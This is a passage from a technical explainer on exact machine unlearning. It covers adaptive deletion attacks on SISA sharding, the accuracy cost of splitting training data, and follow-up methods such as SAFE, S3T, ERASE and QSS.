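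An attacker now requests deletion of every example that the system labels correctly. Only pairs that share a shard remain, so the system gets every remaining example wrong. Full retraining would draw a new partition, and the retrained system would get about two-thirds of these examples right. The surviving models contain nothing learned from the deleted examples, but the attacker's choice of requests has selected a partition that a fresh random draw would almost never produce.

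*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls a requester nonadaptive if they choose the whole sequence of deletion requests after seeing the first model but before any update. The attacker above could do that, so under this looser definition, SISA's guarantee fails even for some nonadaptive requests.

Gupta and colleagues also attacked real networks trained on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They used two or six shards and made the constituent models public. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about examples they trained on, so the attacker guessed that each example came from the shard whose model gave its correct label the highest confidence. The researchers then deleted the examples that seemed to come from half of the shards. After full retraining, by symmetry, the models for those shards would be less accurate than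 the others half of the time. With SISA, the frequency differed from one half by more than chance would explain on all three datasets.

### Hiding the partition

The proposed repair uses differential privacy to limit what the published outputs reveal about the random choices made in training, including the partition, rather than about people's data, as is usual. If the outputs reveal almost nothing about the partition, requests based on them are almost independent of it, and the proof for fixed requests nearly applies.

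Two changes to SISA make this possible. First, each shard includes each example independently with probability 1/S, so an example may land in several shards or in none. With 20 shards, about 36% of the examples would land in none. Second, the provider adds randomness to the vote. Every prediction reveals a little more about the partition, so after a certain number of predictions the provider has to draw a new partition and retrain everything.

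The resulting guarantee is approximate. Except with probability γ over the requests, the chance of any outcome after deletion is at most e^α times its chance after full retraining, plus β. Exact unlearning would make all three numbers zero. If ε measures how much the outputs reveal about the random choices, and δ is a small allowance for failure, Gupta and colleagues prove that

α = O(ε²S + S√(δ/ε)) and β = γ = O(√(e^(−ε²S) + S√(δ/ε))).

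Raising ε²S increases α, and lowering it increases β. If the hidden constants are 1, reducing β to 1% requires an α of at least 9.2, which would let an outcome be 10,000 times as likely after deletion as after full retraining. With ε = 0.5, δ at one in a million and a privacy loss of 0.01 per prediction, the provider could also answer only 22 queries before retraining everything. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their constants rarely give useful guarantees in realistic settings.

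The experiments were more encouraging. Adding modest noise to the training updates made the attack's results statistically indistinguishable from chance, with only a modest loss in the model's accuracy. However, the experiments show protection against only one attack, and the noise was far too weak for the theorem to apply.

The attacks also need many deletions, about two-thirds of the data in the lookup-table example and roughly half in the experiments. At one request per million examples, an attacker could skew the partition much less, though the exact guarantee would still not hold. A provider worried about adaptive requests could occasionally draw a new random partition and retrain everything, which removes any skew from past requests.

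## What splitting the data costs in accuracy, and the methods that followed

A SISA system usually predicts less accurately than one model trained on all the data, because each constituent model learns from only a fraction of it. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy of less than 2 percentage points on two simple tasks but more than 19 on ImageNet. Most later methods reduce this drop by starting from a pretrained model, so they can delete only the data added after pretraining.

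### Why voting recovers only part of the loss

A large network trained on a small shard can fit its own examples almost perfectly and still do poorly on new ones. Voting helps when the models make different mistakes. If 21 models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 83% of the time, compared with 60% if they all make the same mistakes.

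SISA's constituent models train on different examples, but Bourtoule and colleagues gave them all the same architecture and training settings, whereas ensembles usually mix different kinds of model. Voting can cancel errors caused by the particular examples in one shard, but the system still can't learn a distinction that requires more examples than any shard contains. Tuning each model separately might help a little, but the number of models to tune grows with the number of shards and slices.

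Voting recovers some of the accuracy lost by splitting the data. On all five datasets where Bourtoule and colleagues compared them, SISA was more accurate than the baseline that trains on a single shard and discards the rest of the data.

### Examples per class

The number of examples of each class in a shard largely explains the results. The table shows the accuracy losses with 20 shards and 50 slices.

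| Dataset | Classes | Examples per class, all data | Examples per class, one shard | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 2 | 125,000 | 6,250 | under 2 |
| SVHN | 10 | 60,483 | 3,024 | under 2 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 1,285 | 64 | 16.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281 | 64 | 19.45 (top-5) |

ImageNet has ten times as many classes as Mini-ImageNet but the same number of examples per class, and splitting the data reduced accuracy by similar amounts on both. With more than 20 shards, even the simple tasks (Purchase, SVHN and handwritten digits) lost over 5 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy falls further as deletions accumulate, because they shrink the shards.

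A single model trained on all of ImageNet gave the right label as its first choice 76.15% of the time (top-1 accuracy) and among its first five choices 92.87% of the time (top-5). SISA with majority voting scored 18.76 points lower on top-1 and 16.14 lower on top-5, so its top five choices missed the right label about 23% of the time instead of 7%. These drops are averages, apparently over several shard counts, which would explain why the top-5 drop is smaller than the one in the table.

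Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered 1.68 points of top-1 accuracy and 4.37 points of top-5 accuracy. The larger top-5 gain makes sense because averaging also uses the probabilities each model gives to classes other than its first choice. On Purchase and SVHN, the two methods performed about equally well.

Bourtoule and colleagues trained models with different numbers of slices, five times each, on SVHN and Purchase, and found that slicing did not lower final accuracy. Models with more slices were less accurate at first, because they had little data to train on, but caught up by the end. Both datasets are simple, though, with thousands of examples per class in each shard, so the result may not hold for ImageNet.

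Splitting the data in two lowers accuracy very little on an easy task. In *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization* (2026), accuracy was 99.78% for a single model and 99.05% for two shards. The gap was wider when faulty sensor readings contaminated the training data, with 97.46% for the single model and 95.69% for two shards.

Small models with few classes can also tolerate far more than 20 shards. Tavory and colleagues tested SISA with up to 200 shards on predicting income (Adult), forest type (Covertype) and the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). The table gives accuracy and the time to retrain one shard.

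| Dataset | Accuracy, 5 shards | Accuracy, 50 shards | Accuracy, 200 shards | Retraining, 5 shards | Retraining, 50 shards | Retraining, 200 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.30% | 83.32% | 81.91% | 6.1 ms | 2.2 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Covertype | 71.99% | 71.46% | 70.60% | 3,379 ms | 160 ms | 25.6 ms |
| SST-2 | 80.73% | 79.82% | 78.56% | 195 ms | 105 ms | 3.5 ms |

Increasing the number of shards fortyfold lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.2 points. This may understate the loss from sharding, because in the paper's main experiments every constituent model also trained on a shared 0.5% of the data. If that was also true here, the shared sample made up half of each model's training data at 200 shards, and deleting anything from it would mean retraining all 200 models.

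Overall accuracy can also change little even when losses on rare classes are heavy. Suppose a fraud detector has only 20 examples of fraud, spread at random over 20 shards. On average, about seven shards would contain no fraud, and their models would never learn to predict it. At least 11 of the other 13 models would have to recognise a fraudulent payment for a majority vote to catch it, and most of them would have trained on only one or two examples of fraud. If fraud made up 0.1% of payments, missing every case would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

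### Starting from a pretrained model

A model that has learned general features from other data needs fewer examples to learn a new task. Bourtoule and colleagues used SISA to adapt a network pretrained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Splitting the data into 10 shards lowered top-1 accuracy by about 4 points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1. Each shard held 50 to 60 examples per class, about as many as in the ImageNet experiment, so pretraining probably accounts for much of the improvement over that experiment. However, CIFAR-100 is a different task, and they report no result for it without pretraining.

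If all the constituent models start from the same pretrained network, the provider can delete only the data used for adaptation. An ImageNet photograph used in pretraining influences every constituent model, and removing its influence would require pretraining again. Bourtoule and colleagues assume that the pretrained network comes from public data, but public data can include personal data.

How much pretraining helps depends on how closely the new task resembles the old one. In *SAFE*, Dukler, Bowman and colleagues (2023) tested SISA on seven image datasets, using a large vision network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a bigger version of ImageNet. They left the network unchanged and trained only small add-on modules, called adapters, on each shard. The table compares SISA with their own method, SAFE.

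| Shards | CIFAR-100, SISA | CIFAR-100, SAFE | Stanford Cars, SISA | Stanford Cars, SAFE | Average of seven, SISA | Average of seven, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84.0% | 84.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| 64 | 80.7% | 82.2% | 17.1% | 47.4% | 68.5% | 79.4% |
| 256 | 77.6% | 80.9% | 7.0% | 36.2% | 63.3% | 77.6% |

Without sharding, accuracy was 83.1% on CIFAR-100, 75.7% on Stanford Cars and 85.0% on average. With 256 shards, each SISA model had about two photographs of each CIFAR-100 class, yet accuracy fell by only 5.5 points. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to tell car models apart, it fell by nearly 69 points. Dukler and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network already contains most of the information needed to classify images like those in its original training data.

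### Letting shards share data

SAFE improves on SISA by letting an adapter train on other shards as well as its own. Deleting an example then means retraining every adapter that used it. If each adapter also trains on d other shards chosen at random, the amount of data to reprocess grows roughly with d². Dukler and colleagues instead divide the shards into groups of d and share data only within each group, so the amount grows with d.

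SAFE also changes which classes are grouped together. With 64 SISA shards, each shard holds a 64th of the examples of every class. SAFE could instead form 64 groups of the same size that each cover a quarter of the classes, with a 16th of the examples of each class. A deletion still affects a 64th of the data, but each adapter has four times as many examples of the class it recognises. An adapter doesn't need examples of every class because it is a yes-or-no classifier for a single class, trained with the rest of its group as counterexamples.

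SAFE was 14 points more accurate than SISA on average with 256 shards, but part of that gain comes from a prototype classifier that SAFE also uses. This classifier averages the pretrained network's features for each class and assigns a new image to the class whose average is most similar. It needs no training, and deleting an example from it takes one subtraction. Used alone, it averaged 77.0% accuracy, almost as much as SAFE with 256 shards, and it beat SAFE on Stanford Cars by 41.0% to 36.2%. Adding it to SISA raised SISA's average from 63.3% to 73.8%. Dukler and colleagues also tried several groupings for SAFE at each shard count and reported the best, which somewhat favours their method.

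Adapters also make sharding less necessary. Dukler and colleagues could train hundreds of shards together in under ten minutes on one graphics card. A provider that can retrain everything that quickly may prefer an unsharded model for its accuracy, unless deletion requests arrive constantly.

### Switching off layers instead of retraining

S3T, the method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, avoids most retraining by confining each slice's influence to certain layers of the network. It uses LoRA, which freezes a pretrained model and trains a small correction for each layer. S3T trains the top layer's correction on slice 1, freezes it, then trains the next layer's correction on slices 1 and 2, and so on downwards. If someone deletes an example from slice 3, the provider switches off the corrections trained at step 3 and later. The earlier corrections remain usable because they were trained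 without slice 3.

A deletion from the first slice a copy was trained on would switch off the whole copy, so S3T trains several copies on the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still has three working steps, trained on slices 2, 3 and 4. If a deletion from slice 2 follows, the third copy still has two, trained on slices 3 and 4. The provider retrains from scratch only when no shard has a working copy left.

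Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with m shards, L slices and B orders, the expected number of requests before a full retraining grows as mL log(m × min(B, L)), compared with mL log m for SISA used without retraining between requests. Increasing the number of orders beyond the number of slices therefore doesn't postpone the full retraining any further, though it can leave a better model in service until then. With 5 shards, 32 slices and 8 orders, S3T handled 1.6 times as many requests as SISA. Over 1,000 requests on CIFAR-10, it cut total deletion time by a factor of 2.8 compared with SISA and 25 compared with full retraining. S3T requires extra training before deployment because every order needs its own copy.

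Before any deletion, models trained slice by slice were about as accurate as models fine-tuned the ordinary way. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 2 13B scored 51.6% with slice-wise training and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, and Llama 3 8B scored 59.6% and 59.2% respectively. Accuracy falls as the provider switches off more layers, because each deletion also removes the effect of the other examples in the same slice. For the same reason, S3T does not strictly achieve exact unlearning between retrainings. The remaining parameters contain nothing learned from the deleted example, but a system retrained from scratch without it would still learn from the rest of its slice.

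### Deleting examples from a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, so deleting data only requires undoing the choice of examples. In *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (2024, later retitled *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*), Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues proposed a way to repeat that choice with little computation.

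Good selection methods group similar examples into clusters and put the most central example of each cluster in the prompt. Removing one example can shift the clusters, so exact unlearning would normally require clustering the whole dataset again. The new method, ERASE, rounds the cluster centres to a coarse grid so that removing one example rarely changes them. For a dataset of N examples, the chance of a change is proportional to 1/N and the computation needed to cluster again is proportional to N, so the expected computation per deletion doesn't depend on the size of the dataset or the model.

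On 15 difficult language tasks, ERASE with three or four examples matched SISA on several but did worse on others, and Muresanu and colleagues could not predict which. ERASE's longer prompts and SISA's multiple models both add computation to every query. Muresanu and colleagues therefore calculated how many queries a service could answer per deletion before each method used more computation overall than ordinary fine-tuning with full retraining after every deletion. On a task about sports, the limit was about 5,200 queries for ERASE with two examples and 2,700 for SISA with four shards. The fine-tuning datasets were tiny, and the limits would rise if retraining took more computation. Even so, a busy service with rare deletions could use more computation running SISA than it saves on retraining.

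### Subtracting stored statistics

Tavory and colleagues at Meta replace most retraining with arithmetic, using a method called Quantized Sufficient Statistics (QSS). They train a small base model on a random 0.5% of the data and freeze it. They then sort all the examples into bins of similar inputs and store the number of examples in each bin and the sum of the base model's errors on them. To make a prediction, the system adds the average error for the input's bin to the base model's output.

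Suppose a bin holds four examples whose errors add up to 0.8, for an average correction of 0.2. Deleting an example with an error of 0.5 leaves a sum of 0.3 over three examples, so the correction becomes 0.1. The provider would get exactly the same correction by refilling the bin without the deleted example. The full method uses several levels of bins, each correcting the errors left by the previous level. Only a deletion from the 0.5% sample requires a complete rebuild.

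QSS deleted data 4 to 483 times as fast as SISA with five shards, counting the time for occasional rebuilds. The largest speed-up was on a dataset of 1.4 million online comments, where a deletion took an average of 0.2 seconds, compared with 109 seconds for SISA. Rebuilding QSS completely took only 44 seconds on that dataset, so part of its advantage comes from training the base model on so little data.

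Five shards is also a slow setting for SISA. On Covertype, QSS was 23 times as fast as five-shard SISA but 10.7 points less accurate. In the separate test described earlier, going from 5 to 200 shards on the same dataset made SISA's retraining 132 times as fast and lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Adding shards therefore looks like a better choice than QSS on Covertype.

QSS came within 2 points of SISA's accuracy, or beat it, on 11 of 15 datasets. On ImageNet it fell 15.6 points short. The bins group inputs by similarity without regard to class. With 1,000 classes, a single bin can contain inputs from many classes, which makes the bin's average correction less useful.

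All these speed and accuracy figures are for QSS-L, a version that deletes only an example's label. Its bins still depend on the deleted example's input. Deleting the label could be enough when an annotator withdraws a judgement, but not when someone wants their photograph removed. QSS-E builds its bins from the 0.5% sample alone, so it can delete the whole example, as SISA does. It was less accurate than QSS-L on all 15 datasets, with a median gap of 5.27 points, so its deficit on ImageNet is larger than 15.6 points.

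A provider can keep three copies of QSS with different samples, so that two can answer queries while one rebuilds. Tavory and colleagues state that a batch would need more than 1,300 deletions to have a 1% chance of including a point from each of the three samples. But their formula, (1 − 0.995^K)³ for K deletions, gives a chance above 1% at 49 deletions.

### Why sharding does not suit language-model pretraining

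None of these methods makes it practical to delete a document from the pretraining data of a large language model. S3T assumes that deletion requests concern only fine-tuning data, and ERASE does not change the model.

Applying SISA to pretraining would still leave each deletion very expensive. If a pretraining run cost $60 million, the average thirtyfold speed-up from 20 shards and 50 slices would reduce the cost of one deletion to $2 million. Batching would spread that cost over more requests, but a batch of 60 would affect nearly every shard. Providers would also have to run all 20 models for every query. Dukler and colleagues consider it prohibitive to store hundreds of independent large models and use them all for prediction, so they use adapters on one shared network. Smaller constituent models would take less compute to run but would probably be less capable.

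Splitting the text would probably harm knowledge of uncommon subjects most, for the same reason that it harms rare classes. A fact that appears in 20 documents would be missing from about seven of 20 shards. Facts about a particular person are often this rare, and deleting every document that mentions the person would also mean retraining the other 13 models.
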